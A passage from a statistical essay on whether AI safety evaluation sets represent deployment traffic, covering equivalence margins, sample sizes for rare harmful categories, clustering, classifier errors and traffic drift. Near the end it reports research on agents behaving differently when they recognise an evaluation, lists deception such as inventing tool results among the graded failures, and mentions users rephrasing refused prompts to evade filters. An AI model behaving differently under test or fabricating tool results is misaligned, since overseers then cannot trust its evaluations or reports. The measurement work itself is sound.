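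Total variation distance is easier to interpret than Euclidean distance. For categories, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. The absolute value function has a sharp corner at zero, where a category has the same share in both distributions. A bootstrap test gets its critical value by simulating from the observed data, and the usual proof that such a test works breaks down at these corners. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (Ostrovski, 2017) avoids them by using a smoothed version of total variation distance.

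Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, found a way to keep the unsmoothed distance. Their test also allows for chance variation in the reference sample. It takes four steps:

1. Calculate the category shares in the evaluation set and in the reference sample, and the distance between them.
2. Among all pairs of distributions that are exactly one margin apart, find the pair that makes the observed counts most likely. If the observed distance already exceeds the margin, use the observed shares instead.
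3. Draw a simulated evaluation set and a simulated reference sample from that pair, and calculate the distance between them. Repeat many times.
4. Certify a match if the observed distance is smaller than 95% of the simulated distances.

The simulations show what distances chance would produce if the two sources were only just too far apart. To pass, the real data have to look closer than that. In some cases the test is slightly conservative, certifying sources at the edge of the margin less than 5% of the time. Bastian and colleagues prove its validity only for large samples, and their proof assumes that every category has a positive share in both sources.

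### What a margin of 0.01 lets through

In such a test, a total variation margin of 0.01 allows no event to differ in probability by more than one percentage point. By a rough calculation, a source that exactly matches the eight-category traffic example would need a sample of about 30,000 prompts to have a good chance of passing.

A source with no harmful prompts would usually pass too. Its total variation distance from traffic is 0.001, a tenth of the margin, because the three harmful categories together make up only 0.1% of traffic. Collecting more prompts would make the source more likely to pass, which would be the correct result because the source is within the margin. The same margin would also allow the share of biological weapons prompts to rise from 0.005% to 1.005%, about 200 times its correct value.

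Euclidean distance has the same weakness. Removing all the harmful prompts moves the shares by a Euclidean distance of about 0.001, far below the margin of 0.15 in Wellek and Ziegler's example.

In principle, a much smaller total variation margin could rule out a complete absence of biological weapons prompts, but it would have to be no larger than 0.00005. That is 200 times smaller than 0.01, so the test would need 40,000 times as many prompts, or more than a billion. Nearly all of them would go toward measuring the common categories more precisely than anyone needs.

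### A relative margin for each category

A more efficient approach is to set a separate margin for each category, as a ratio. The developer might require the share of biological weapons prompts in the source to be between half and double their share of traffic. A source with no such prompts would then be outside the margin, however rare they are in traffic.

The number of prompts required follows from the expected count *E*, the observed count *O* and a normal approximation on the logarithmic scale:

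1. For a rare category, the variance of the count is about equal to its mean. If the source matches traffic, ln(*O*/*E*) therefore has a standard error of about 1/√*E*.
2. A factor of two in either direction corresponds to ln 2 = 0.693 above or below zero. To certify a match at the 5% level, ln(*O*/*E*) must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits.
3. An 80% chance of passing leaves a 10% chance of failing on each side. This requires another 1.282 standard errors of room.
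4. Setting 0.693 = (1.645 + 1.282)/√*E* gives *E* = (2.927/0.693)² ≈ 18.

Since biological weapons prompts have a share of 0.00005, an expected count of 18 requires 18/0.00005 = 360,000 prompts. This approximation slightly underestimates the size needed, because with exact Poisson probabilities a set of 360,000 passes about 75% of the time. Reaching 80% takes an expected count of about 20, or 400,000 prompts, and the set then passes if it contains between 16 and 29 prompts about biological weapons. The direct count needed about as many prompts to detect a source with half the correct share, since both tasks involve distinguishing the full share from half of it.

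Tighter margins cost far more:

| Margin | Expected count | Self-harm | Violent wrongdoing | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 18 | 22,500 | 120,000 | 360,000 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 52 | 65,000 | 350,000 | 1.0 million |
| Factor of 1.25 | 172 | 215,000 | 1.1 million | 3.4 million |
| Factor of 1.1 | 943 | 1.2 million | 6.3 million | 19 million |

The last three columns give the number of prompts for each category. The same prompts serve for every category, so a developer who wants to certify all of them needs only as many prompts as the rarest category requires. If every category has to pass, the developer doesn't need a stricter significance level either. At 360,000 prompts, the expected counts for self-harm and violent wrongdoing are 288 and 54, so a matching source would almost always pass on both.

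A factor of two would be far too loose for common categories, since it would let the share of writing requests be anything from 15% to 60%. The developer can use a tighter ratio for these categories without needing a larger set. The three-point margin for writing requests was already a relative margin of 10%, and a set of 2,000 was large enough for it.

These figures assume that the source matches traffic exactly. If biological weapons prompts were 1.5 times as common in the source as in traffic, the source would still be within the factor-of-two margin, but the developer would need about a million prompts for an 80% chance of showing that it is.

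### When the reference is uncertain

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the correct share. In practice it comes from a reference sample, which has its own chance variation. If the reference sample contains *R* prompts in the category, the squared standard error of the log ratio rises from 1/*E* to

1/*E* + 1/*R*.

For a factor of two, this sum can be at most 1/17.8. The reference sample contributes part of the sum, so the evaluation set can contribute at most the remainder.

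| Reference sample | Expected biological weapons prompts in it | Evaluation set needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share known exactly | n/a | 360,000 |
| 10 million | 500 | 370,000 |
| 1 million | 50 | 550,000 |
| 500,000 | 25 | 1.2 million |
| 400,000 | 20 | 3.3 million |
| 350,000 or fewer | 17.5 or fewer | No size is enough |

A developer with 350,000 reference prompts cannot reach 80% power even with an unlimited evaluation set, because the reference share is too uncertain. If both samples are the same size, each needs about 710,000 prompts to reach that power.

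### How the cost grows with the number of categories

Computer scientists have studied how many samples it takes to compare distributions with very many categories, *k*. This work is relevant to prompts because a developer might sort them into thousands of narrow topics. The results describe how the number of samples grows with *k* and usually leave out constant factors, so they don't give usable sample sizes.

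Suppose first that a test must distinguish a source that matches the reference exactly from one that is far away, for instance at a total variation distance of 0.25 or more. The test needs a number of samples proportional to √*k*, where *k* is the number of topics. With a million equally common topics, √*k* is only 1,000, so most topics would never appear in the sample. The test can still work by counting pairs of prompts that share a topic. A sample of 1,000 contains about 500,000 pairs, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a topic. An uneven distribution produces more shared topics than an even one, and a few thousand samples are enough to reveal the excess.

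Passing a test of this kind is some evidence that a set is close to traffic, because theorists have proved that the test has power against every distribution that is far away. However, the test may also reject a source that is close to traffic but not identical to it. A tolerant test must also accept every source within a distance *ε*<sub>1</sub> of the reference, while still rejecting every source at a distance of *ε*<sub>2</sub> or more.

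Tolerance is expensive. If *ε*<sub>1</sub> is half of *ε*<sub>2</sub> and both are constants, the number of samples grows like *k*/log *k* instead of √*k*. For a million topics that is about 72,000 instead of 1,000, before constant factors. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost between these two extremes. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

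√*k*/*ε*<sub>2</sub>² + (*k*/log *k*) × max{*ε*<sub>1</sub>/*ε*<sub>2</sub>², (*ε*<sub>1</sub>/*ε*<sub>2</sub>²)²}.

The distances in this formula are sums of absolute differences, which are twice the total variation distance. The first term is the number of samples needed to test exact equality, and the second is the number added by allowing tolerance. Canonne and colleagues were surprised that the second term depends on *ε*<sub>1</sub>/*ε*<sub>2</sub>² and not on the simpler ratio *ε*<sub>1</sub>/*ε*<sub>2</sub>. When *ε*<sub>1</sub> is small enough, the first term dominates and tolerance adds little to the total. With 10,000 topics and *ε*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, that holds for *ε*<sub>1</sub> up to about 0.01, again ignoring constants.

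The number of samples needed also depends on how the developer measures distance. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, compared several measures. When the reference shares are known, a test can tolerate small differences in chi-square divergence, a population version of Pearson's statistic, with only about √*k* samples. When the reference is itself a sample, the same tolerance requires about *k*/log *k*.

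They also found that if the reference distribution can be anything, no number of samples is enough to tell an exact match from a source that is far away in chi-square divergence. Balakrishnan and Wasserman explain that this measure is extremely sensitive to small changes in small shares. Relative margins have the same problem, because a factor-of-two margin requires more prompts for rarer categories. A developer therefore has to decide how rare a category can be and still get its own margin.

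For comparisons in total variation distance, Balakrishnan and Wasserman report that once the reference sample has at least as many prompts as there are categories, the number of evaluation prompts required grows at the same rate as if the category shares were known. But they caution that many tests in this literature contain unspecified constants, so an analyst can't set those tests to a 5% error rate.

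### Why rare categories drop out of the theory

The √*k* rate describes the hardest case, in which all categories are equally common. Real traffic is uneven and often easier to test. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, found the number of samples required for each particular reference distribution, up to constant factors. To test for an exact match against a distance of *ε*, again measured as a sum of absolute differences, the analyst removes the most common category and the rarest categories, up to a total share proportional to *ε*. The number of samples is then proportional to the larger of 1/*ε* and

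(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>2/3</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>2/3</sup> + …)<sup>3/2</sup> / *ε*²,

where the sum covers the categories that remain.

In the traffic example, the numerator is 1.35 with the harmful categories and 1.33 without them, so including them barely changes the required sample size. This is because Valiant and Valiant's test checks the rarest categories only for a combined excess. For a total variation distance of 0.01, *ε* is 0.02, and the test pools the rarest categories up to a combined share of *ε*/8, or 0.25%. Here, those are the three harmful categories. The test rejects if they make up more than 3*ε*/16, or 0.375%, of the evaluation set, so harmful prompts could be more than three times as common as they should be without causing a rejection.

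The test is working correctly here, since a source with no harmful prompts is within 0.01 of traffic. Canonne and colleagues found that the rarest categories also drop out of the bound for tolerant testing. The low sample sizes in this theory hold for a definition of closeness that ignores rare harmful requests.

### When "close" is the null hypothesis

*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem from particle physics. Physicists compare collision data with the Standard Model's predictions, but they compute those predictions with imperfect simulators, so a small mismatch does not indicate new physics. The null hypothesis, like the one Hodges and Lehmann proposed, therefore includes small mismatches, and rejecting it is evidence of a mismatch too large for simulator error to explain.

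Such a test suits a developer who expects small differences, for example because the reference sample is a month old, and wants an alarm only for larger ones, but passing it does not show closeness.

Kania and colleagues find that an analyst can tolerate a small mismatch without losing power, but that beyond a certain point, tolerating more reduces power. In a simplified model with normally distributed data in *d* dimensions, they also show that the chi-square statistic is a poor choice because a statistic that adds up absolute values instead of squares can tolerate a mismatch about *d*<sup>1/4</sup> times as large, or 10 times when *d* is 10,000.

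### Closeness without categories

Testing the embeddings of the prompts directly would avoid the need for categories, but without further assumptions it cannot show that two distributions are close in total variation distance. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that for continuous data, any valid 95% upper bound on this distance must equal 1, its largest possible value, at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the two distributions are identical and the samples are enormous. Two samples of continuous data never share a point, so the data cannot rule out that the distributions have no points in common.

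Their solution is to add the same kind of random noise to both samples and bound the distance between the blurred distributions. The amount of noise acts as a second margin, because enough noise makes any two distributions look alike. For prompts, the noise could blur a dangerous chemistry question into the harmless ones around it. Blurring also never increases the distance, so a source with no harmful prompts would still be at most 0.001 from traffic.

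*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* uses maximum mean discrepancy, which doesn't need blurring. One version of the test relies on a normal approximation and can certify too many bad matches when the margin is small. A bootstrap version controls this error better but has less power. Neither version solves the problem of missing rare categories.

Equivalence tests also exist for a single number such as a harm score. Frey (2008), in *An exact distribution-free one-sample test for equivalence*, developed a counterpart of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Frey's test can show that the gap between two cumulative curves never exceeds a stated limit. With any limit above 0.001, it would pass a source with no harmful prompts.

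Wellek's test for continuous data needs few observations. With a maximum gap of 0.15, a sample of 100 from a matching source passes 98.6% of the time. The test needs so few because it assumes that if the source's curve differs from the traffic curve *F*, it has the form *F*<sup>*θ*</sup> for some number *θ*. If the test were applied to a perfect harm score, this assumption would make the share of harmful prompts in the source about *θ* times the share in traffic, and a pass would certify that *θ* lies between 0.66 and 1.51. A set of 100 prompts, which would usually contain no harmful ones, would then appear to show that the harmful share is about right. That conclusion would come almost entirely from the assumption, which rules out a source that matches traffic except that it has no harmful prompts.

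### Who sets the margin

We can use statistical theory to calculate how much data a margin requires, but not to decide what the margin should be. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* proposes deriving it from the data, as the smallest margin at which the test would reach a chosen power. That margin reflects how small a difference the sample can rule out, and it's a poor standard for a safety claim because a developer who collected fewer prompts would get a wider margin.

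In drug testing, regulators set the margin. They generally accept a generic drug if the 90% confidence interval for its average absorption, relative to the original, lies between 80% and 125%. The same margin for biological weapons prompts would be the factor of 1.25 in the table above, which requires 3.4 million prompts.

AI regulation has no comparable number. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" and relevant for the system's intended purpose, and to have "appropriate statistical properties", but it gives no distance, margin or error rate. The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Article 10 doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot unless it counts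 as a high-risk system, which depends mainly on its intended use.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US agency NIST asks developers to demonstrate performance under "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", but it does not specify how similar the conditions must be.

For now, developers choose the margin, and they have an interest in choosing one that their evaluation sets can meet. Fixing the margin in writing before anyone sees the counts prevents the most obvious abuse. Publishing the confidence interval for each category also helps, because readers can then apply their own margins. For the set with 610 writing requests, the 90% interval runs from 28.8% to 32.2%, so a reader who insists on a margin of two percentage points can see that the set narrowly fails. For biological weapons, a set of 2,000 prompts with none in that category gives a 95% upper limit of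 0.15%, which is 30 times the share in traffic, and a lower limit of zero.

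## Problems with the sample of real traffic

The tests described so far assume that the reference sample consists of independent, correctly labeled draws from the traffic the developer cares about. Real samples violate every part of this assumption, and the errors are worst for rare categories. One persistent account can supply most of the biological weapons prompts in a sample of a million. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand will produce about 20 false alarms for every real prompt about biological weapons. Samples also omit some kinds of traffic entirely, and traffic changes over time, partly in response to the model the developer is about to release.

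### Related prompts from the same user

People usually send several related prompts, as they rephrase requests, ask follow-up questions and reuse templates. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts from WildChat and found signs that high-volume users send repetitive, templated prompts. Variations on one template appeared several times.

This repetition isn't a problem if a developer picks individual prompts at random from all of last month's traffic, because the prompts are then independent draws from that traffic. Williams and colleagues sampled single user messages in roughly this way. Repetition matters when a developer samples whole conversations or accounts, or wants to draw conclusions about next month, when some of the users will be different.

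The design effect measures the loss of information. If a sample consists of clusters of *m* prompts each, and *ρ* is the correlation between prompts in the same cluster, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of 10 prompts and 3.4 for clusters of 25. A reference sample of a million prompts would then be equivalent to about 530,000 or 290,000 independent ones. Certifying the share of biological weapons prompts within a factor of two with 80% power requires more than 350,000 independent reference prompts, whatever the size of the evaluation set, so the sample with clusters of 25 would be too small.

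Evaluation sets have clusters too, because their writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts led to harmful responses about half the time. The report doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, the rate users would experience.

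Kaur warns that the design effect only approximates the change in variance. An effective sample size is not a real count of prompts, so an analyst shouldn't put it into exact formulas that require one. A beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own rate, is more accurate.

### The Rao–Scott correction

Clustering can make Pearson's chi-square test reject too many true matches. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Neyman smooth-type goodness-of-fit tests in complex surveys*, simulated samples of 50 clusters with 15 observations each, spread over ten equally common categories. At the 5% level, the test's false-alarm rate was close to 5% with a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, but rose to about 18% at 0.3 and 76% at 0.6. These correlations are for a hidden variable that the simulation used to assign categories. The correlation between the categories themselves was much lower, so the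 values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 can't be used directly in the formula above.

The usual remedy comes from the statisticians J. N. K. Rao and A. J. Scott. Rao and Scott (1984), in *On Chi-Squared Tests for Multiway Contingency Tables*, showed that under clustering, Pearson's statistic varies like a weighted sum of independent chi-square variables, with weights that depend on the design effects. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* gives the formulas for two versions of the correction. The first-order version divides *X*² by an average design effect,

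*D* = [(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)*d*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>)*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + (1 − *s<sub>K</sub>*)*d<sub>K</sub>*] / (*K* − 1),

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the design effect for category *k*. The second-order version also adjusts for differences between the design effects, by dividing the statistic again and reducing the degrees of freedom.

Suppose a developer builds an evaluation set of a million prompts from whole conversations, and every conversation about biological weapons contains 15 such prompts. That category has a design effect of about 15. If the other seven categories each have a design effect of 1, *D* is 3.

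| Test | *X*² must exceed | Rejects a true match |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, uncorrected | 14.07 | about 50% |
| First-order correction | 42 | about 10% |
| Second-order correction | 64 | about 5% |

The first-order correction is not enough here because it averages the large design effect of one rare category with the small design effects of the other seven. The second-order correction makes the test valid again but leaves it little power. A source with no biological weapons prompts would add 50 to the statistic, but the corrected test would reject it only about 3% of the time. Counting conversations works better. A matching set would contain 3.3 conversations about biological weapons on average and would contain none only 3.6% of the time, so a developer could reject any set with none. But this direct count needs about 900,000 prompts instead of 60,000.

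The blog post *tables with zeroes* (2022) shows that the versions of the Rao–Scott test in the statistical programs R and Stata don't break down when a category is empty, contrary to what some statisticians have written. In its simulation of small clustered samples, a quarter of the Rao–Scott p-values were below 0.25, as they should be, while a quarter of those from the Wald test, a simple alternative, were below 0.04. These methods can still fail when data are very sparse. The user whose question prompted the post had so few observations in some cells that even a newer test would not run.

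### When one user supplies most of a category

Suppose 40 of the 50 biological weapons prompts in a reference sample of a million came from one account running a script, and the other ten came from ten different people. The standard error of 14% given earlier was calculated as if all 50 were independent. If users arrive at random and each brings all of their prompts, the variance of the count is the sum of the squares of each user's prompt count, 40² + 10 = 1,610, instead of 50. This raises the standard error to 80% of the estimate. For predicting the share in a future month, the 50 prompts give about as much precision as 1.6 independent ones.

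Using the average cluster size would understate the design effect. These 11 users sent an average of 4.5 biological weapons prompts each, which suggests a design effect of no more than 4.5, but the true figure is 32. If the developer banned the account that sent most of these prompts, their share would fall from 0.005% to 0.001%.

The contractor chats described earlier had this kind of concentration, since nearly all their flagged biology transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams and red-teaming. A developer should therefore report how many accounts supplied each rare category and check whether the conclusion holds without the account that supplied the most.

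Keeping only one prompt per user removes the clusters, but the sample then estimates an average over users instead of over prompts, so someone who sends one prompt counts as much as someone who sends a thousand. The choice of unit can make a large difference. For example, OpenAI's figure for suicidal thinking is three times as high for users as for messages.

### False flags in rare categories

Nobody can read a million prompts, so developers usually rely on a classifier to sort them. Two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the fraction of prompts in a category that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of prompts outside the category that it flags.

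Consider a classifier for biological weapons with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 prompts from traffic, about five concern biological weapons:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from traffic | 4.5 | 100 | 104.5 |
| Prompts from a source with none on the subject | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The total varies by about 10 from one sample to the next, so the two sources look almost the same. A developer who compared only the number of flags would need about 3.1 million prompts for an 80% chance of noticing the missing category, whereas a direct count with perfect labels would need 60,000.

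The false-positive rate matters far more than sensitivity when a category is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the flagged items are mistakes. Low sensitivity can at worst reduce the estimate to zero, whereas false positives make the flagged share 21 times the true share in the biological weapons example.

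If the classifier makes the same errors on the evaluation set and the reference sample, a test that compares their labels is still valid but loses power. But the error rates may differ, because prompts written for a test may be clearer or more formal than those of real users. A false-positive rate of 0.12% in one sample and 0.10% in the other would create a difference four times as large as the whole biological weapons category.

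### Correcting for label errors

If an analyst knows both error rates, they can work back from the flagged share to the true one. Let *s* be the true share, *p* the flagged share, *r* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Flags come from both kinds of prompt, so *p* = *rs* + *f*(1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

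*s* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

For 104.5 flags in 100,000 prompts, this gives the correct share of 0.005%. But in about three samples out of ten, chance would produce fewer than 100 flags, making the estimated share negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists frequent negative estimates as one of the method's two main weaknesses. The other is that it treats the error rates as known exactly, when researchers have to estimate them.

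*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second weakness with HIV tests on 225 pregnant women. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction reduced the estimate to 2.4%. But the false-positive rate came from a study with only 32 women who did not have HIV, one of whom had tested positive. When the uncertainty in that rate was included, the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the corrected estimate.

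Estimating the share of rare prompts takes much more data. If staff checked 10,000 harmless prompts and the classifier had flagged ten, the standard error of its false-positive rate would be 0.03 percentage points, about six times the share of biological weapons prompts. Staff would have to check about two million prompts to reduce the resulting error to half that share.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because the prompts needed to estimate it are rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen estimator to language models that grade responses, and estimates their error rates from a set labeled by humans. A random set of 100,000 prompts would contain only about five on biological weapons, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 60%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of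 the failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. It argues that when such a judge flags nothing, no correction can bound the true rate without independent human labels. If the judge's sensitivity were known to be 20%, zero flags would still give an upper limit on the true rate, five times as high as for a perfect judge, but measuring that sensitivity requires human labels.

The error rates also have to apply to the sample being measured. Dobi and colleagues note that high-risk content may be harder to label, so error rates from a convenient validation set can mislead. They recommend estimating the error rates on a random part of the same sample. Pinterest reports uncorrected figures until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, whereas in the biological weapons example it is 96% of the measured rate.

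For such a rare category, the solution that takes the least work is to have people read everything the classifier flags. In the example, that means about 105 prompts, of which four or five would actually belong to the category. If the readers make no mistakes, this removes the false flags, and the direct count needs about 67,000 prompts instead of 60,000. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a similar approach to find pregnant women in police reports of car crashes. It first selects a group of reports in which these cases are about a thousand times as common as in the whole collection, then corrects for classifier errors only within that group. Neither approach finds cases that the first step missed.

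### Traffic missing from the sample

A reference sample can only represent the traffic that the developer is able and permitted to analyze. For the ChatGPT part of their study, Williams and colleagues used conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 models and left out:

- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- traffic from OpenAI's own employees
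- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations
- the API, through which other companies' programs call the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process

They describe their rates as most representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic".

Some exclusions improve a sample. Removing employees, for example, keeps internal safety tests from inflating the share of harmful prompts. Other exclusions could remove the prompts that matter most. People planning serious harm have a reason to use Temporary Chats or opt out of data sharing, although the study doesn't show how many do. API traffic may include automated misuse at volumes no person could produce by typing.

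Suppose the sample covers 80% of traffic, prompts about biological weapons make up 0.005% of that portion, and they are ten times as common in the other 20%. They then make up 0.014% of all traffic, 2.8 times their share of the sample. An evaluation set that matched the sample perfectly would fall outside a factor-of-two margin around their overall share. The total variation distance between the sample and all traffic could be as high as 0.2.

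If the sample comes from only a slice of deployment traffic, no test on the sample can detect the omission, and collecting more traffic from the same slice does not help. The developer can claim only that the evaluation set matches that slice. A broader claim needs separate evidence about the excluded traffic.

### How prompts change over time

Seegmiller and Preum's LENS study gives the most detailed public evidence on how prompts shift. They built 192 comparisons from WildChat: 64 across time, 56 between groups of users and 72 between regions. For the time comparisons, they sorted prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 consecutive periods. Each comparison was between prompts from the periods up to some date and prompts from a single later period.

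These comparisons produced the average MAUVE scores given earlier, 0.54 across time and 0.05 across regions. Similarity declined as the gap in time grew. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format, while earlier ones were more casual and exploratory.

LENS measures how far later prompts had moved from the data used to fine-tune a model. It does not compare an evaluation set with traffic. The time scores are still relevant to a developer who builds an evaluation set from several months of old prompts, because that set would go out of date in the same way. They may not apply to a large commercial service, since WildChat's users came for free access and a few heavy users could have skewed the mix of prompts. For the regions, repetitive prompts from a handful of people might also explain part of the very low score.

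Williams and colleagues looked at how often models misbehaved from week to week. For the median category, this rate varied more within a deployment than between one deployment and the next. For categories above the 75th percentile of variation, it varied more between deployments. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during deployments, so not all of the variation comes from users.

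A long sampling window covers seasonal changes such as school terms, but recent prompts are probably closer to what the next model will receive. Williams and colleagues used a long window and later thought a recent one might have been better. Either way, the sample should cover more than one day. A million prompts from one Tuesday would give very precise shares for that Tuesday, but they count as only one cluster for predicting other days.

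### How a new model changes its own traffic

The release itself causes part of the change. If a new model can use new tools or complete longer tasks, users will send it requests that nobody sent to its predecessor. Williams and colleagues caution that recent traffic may not match the traffic of a more capable model, and that their results provide little evidence about sudden jumps in capability.

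A new model changes conversations even if users arrive with the same requests. A user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so a sample of long conversations reflects the old model's behavior as well as the users'. If the new model refuses a request that the old one answered, some people will give up, while others will rephrase it, split it into harmless-looking pieces or present it as fiction. The old traffic would not contain these follow-up prompts because the old model answered the original request.

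Safeguards have a similar effect over weeks and months. People who want to misuse a model learn which wordings a filter blocks, share the ones that get through, or move to another service. Recognizable biological weapons prompts could become a smaller share of traffic while the number of attempts stays the same, and a classifier trained on last year's wording would miss the disguised prompts. Traffic therefore diverges from the evaluation set fastest in the categories where people are trying to get around the safeguards.

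A margin certified before release does not allow for any of this. Suppose the share of biological weapons prompts in the source was within a factor of two of their share in last month's traffic. If their share in traffic then changes by a factor of 1.5, the source and the traffic could differ by a factor of three. The developer can check by drawing a new reference sample after release, but the model is already in use by then.

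## Whether matching prompts predict failures in deployment

If an evaluation set's prompts have the same distribution as deployment traffic, and the model behaves the same way in both settings, it will fail at the same rate in both. If the distributions match only approximately, the failure rates can differ by as much as the total variation distance between them, which is usually far larger than the rate of a rare failure. Forecasts based on real prompts have been more accurate than this worst case. When OpenAI replayed old conversations through new models, the median error in the predicted failure rates was 1.5-fold, although one forecast was 21 times too low. The largest errors came mainly from how OpenAI ran the replays rather than from outdated prompts.

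### What total variation distance guarantees

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of prompt *x* in traffic, *q*(*x*) its probability in the source of the evaluation set, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the model fails on it. The difference between the two failure rates is

*F*<sub>traffic</sub> − *F*<sub>source</sub> = sum over all prompts of [*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*).

A limit on this difference follows in three steps:

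1. Since *f*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if the model always fails on prompts that are more common in traffic than in the source, and never fails on any others.
2. In that case, the sum is the difference between the probabilities that traffic and the source give to one event, namely drawing a prompt that is more common in traffic.
3. No event has a larger difference, so the sum equals the total variation distance *d*. Swapping the two sources gives the same limit in the other direction.

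The failure rates therefore differ by at most *d*. If the model fails at most 20% of the time on every prompt, they differ by at most 0.2*d*.

This limit is absolute, so it is weak for rare failures. In the earlier example of a model that fails mostly on harmful prompts, leaving those prompts out lowered the measured failure rate from 0.03% to 0.01%. Harmful prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, so the limit is 0.1 percentage points, well above the 0.02-point drop.

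A distance of 0.01 is too large to be useful when the failure rate on the evaluation set is 1 in 100,000, because the rate in traffic could be anything from zero to 1,001 in 100,000. To show that it is at most 2 in 100,000, the developer would need a distance of no more than 0.00001. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 took about 30,000 prompts in the eight-category example. The number of prompts grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.00001 would need about 30 billion.

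### Why equal category shares give no such limit

Even 30 billion prompts would only show that the category shares are close, but the inequality uses the distance between the distributions of the prompts themselves. A category can have the same share in the evaluation set and in deployment but different failure rates, as the self-harm example showed, and the two distributions of prompts within it can be far apart.

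Suppose mathematics makes up 15% of both traffic and the evaluation set. Half of the mathematics prompts in traffic ask for a numerical calculation, and the model fails on 1% of those and on nothing else. If the mathematics prompts in the set all ask for proofs, the developer will measure a failure rate of zero, while the rate in traffic is 75 in 100,000. The category shares match, but the distance between the prompt distributions is at least 0.075.

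Testing the text directly doesn't solve the problem. Hore and Barber's result on continuous data, which covers embeddings, shows that samples alone can't give a useful upper limit on total variation distance. The practical way to get a distance of zero is to draw the prompts at random from traffic, because the sampling method then guarantees that distance without a test.

### When the model behaves differently under test

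The inequality also assumes that the model has the same chance of failing on a given prompt in testing and in deployment. That can be false if the tools work differently during a test or if the model recognizes the test.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in production. All six models they studied had lower success rates in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed its success rate substantially, and giving it a false objective changed the rate in the opposite direction. The evaluation and production situations were not identical, so task differences may explain part of the gap.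 The experiment with stated objectives is stronger evidence that a model's beliefs about a test can change its failure rate.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's deployment simulation gets its prompts by sampling traffic. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
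2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehavior with an automated audit.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every category of failure and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real responses and compare.

The method simulates only one response per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to that response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

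The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A GPT-5 grader checked them for 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The others were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing tool results.

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, which means that they published them with the planned tests before seeing the results:

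- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each failure stayed as common as it was with GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
- No new type of misaligned behavior would reach the 0.00286% threshold described earlier.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type, which is consistent with the last hypothesis.

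### Predicting which failures would become more common

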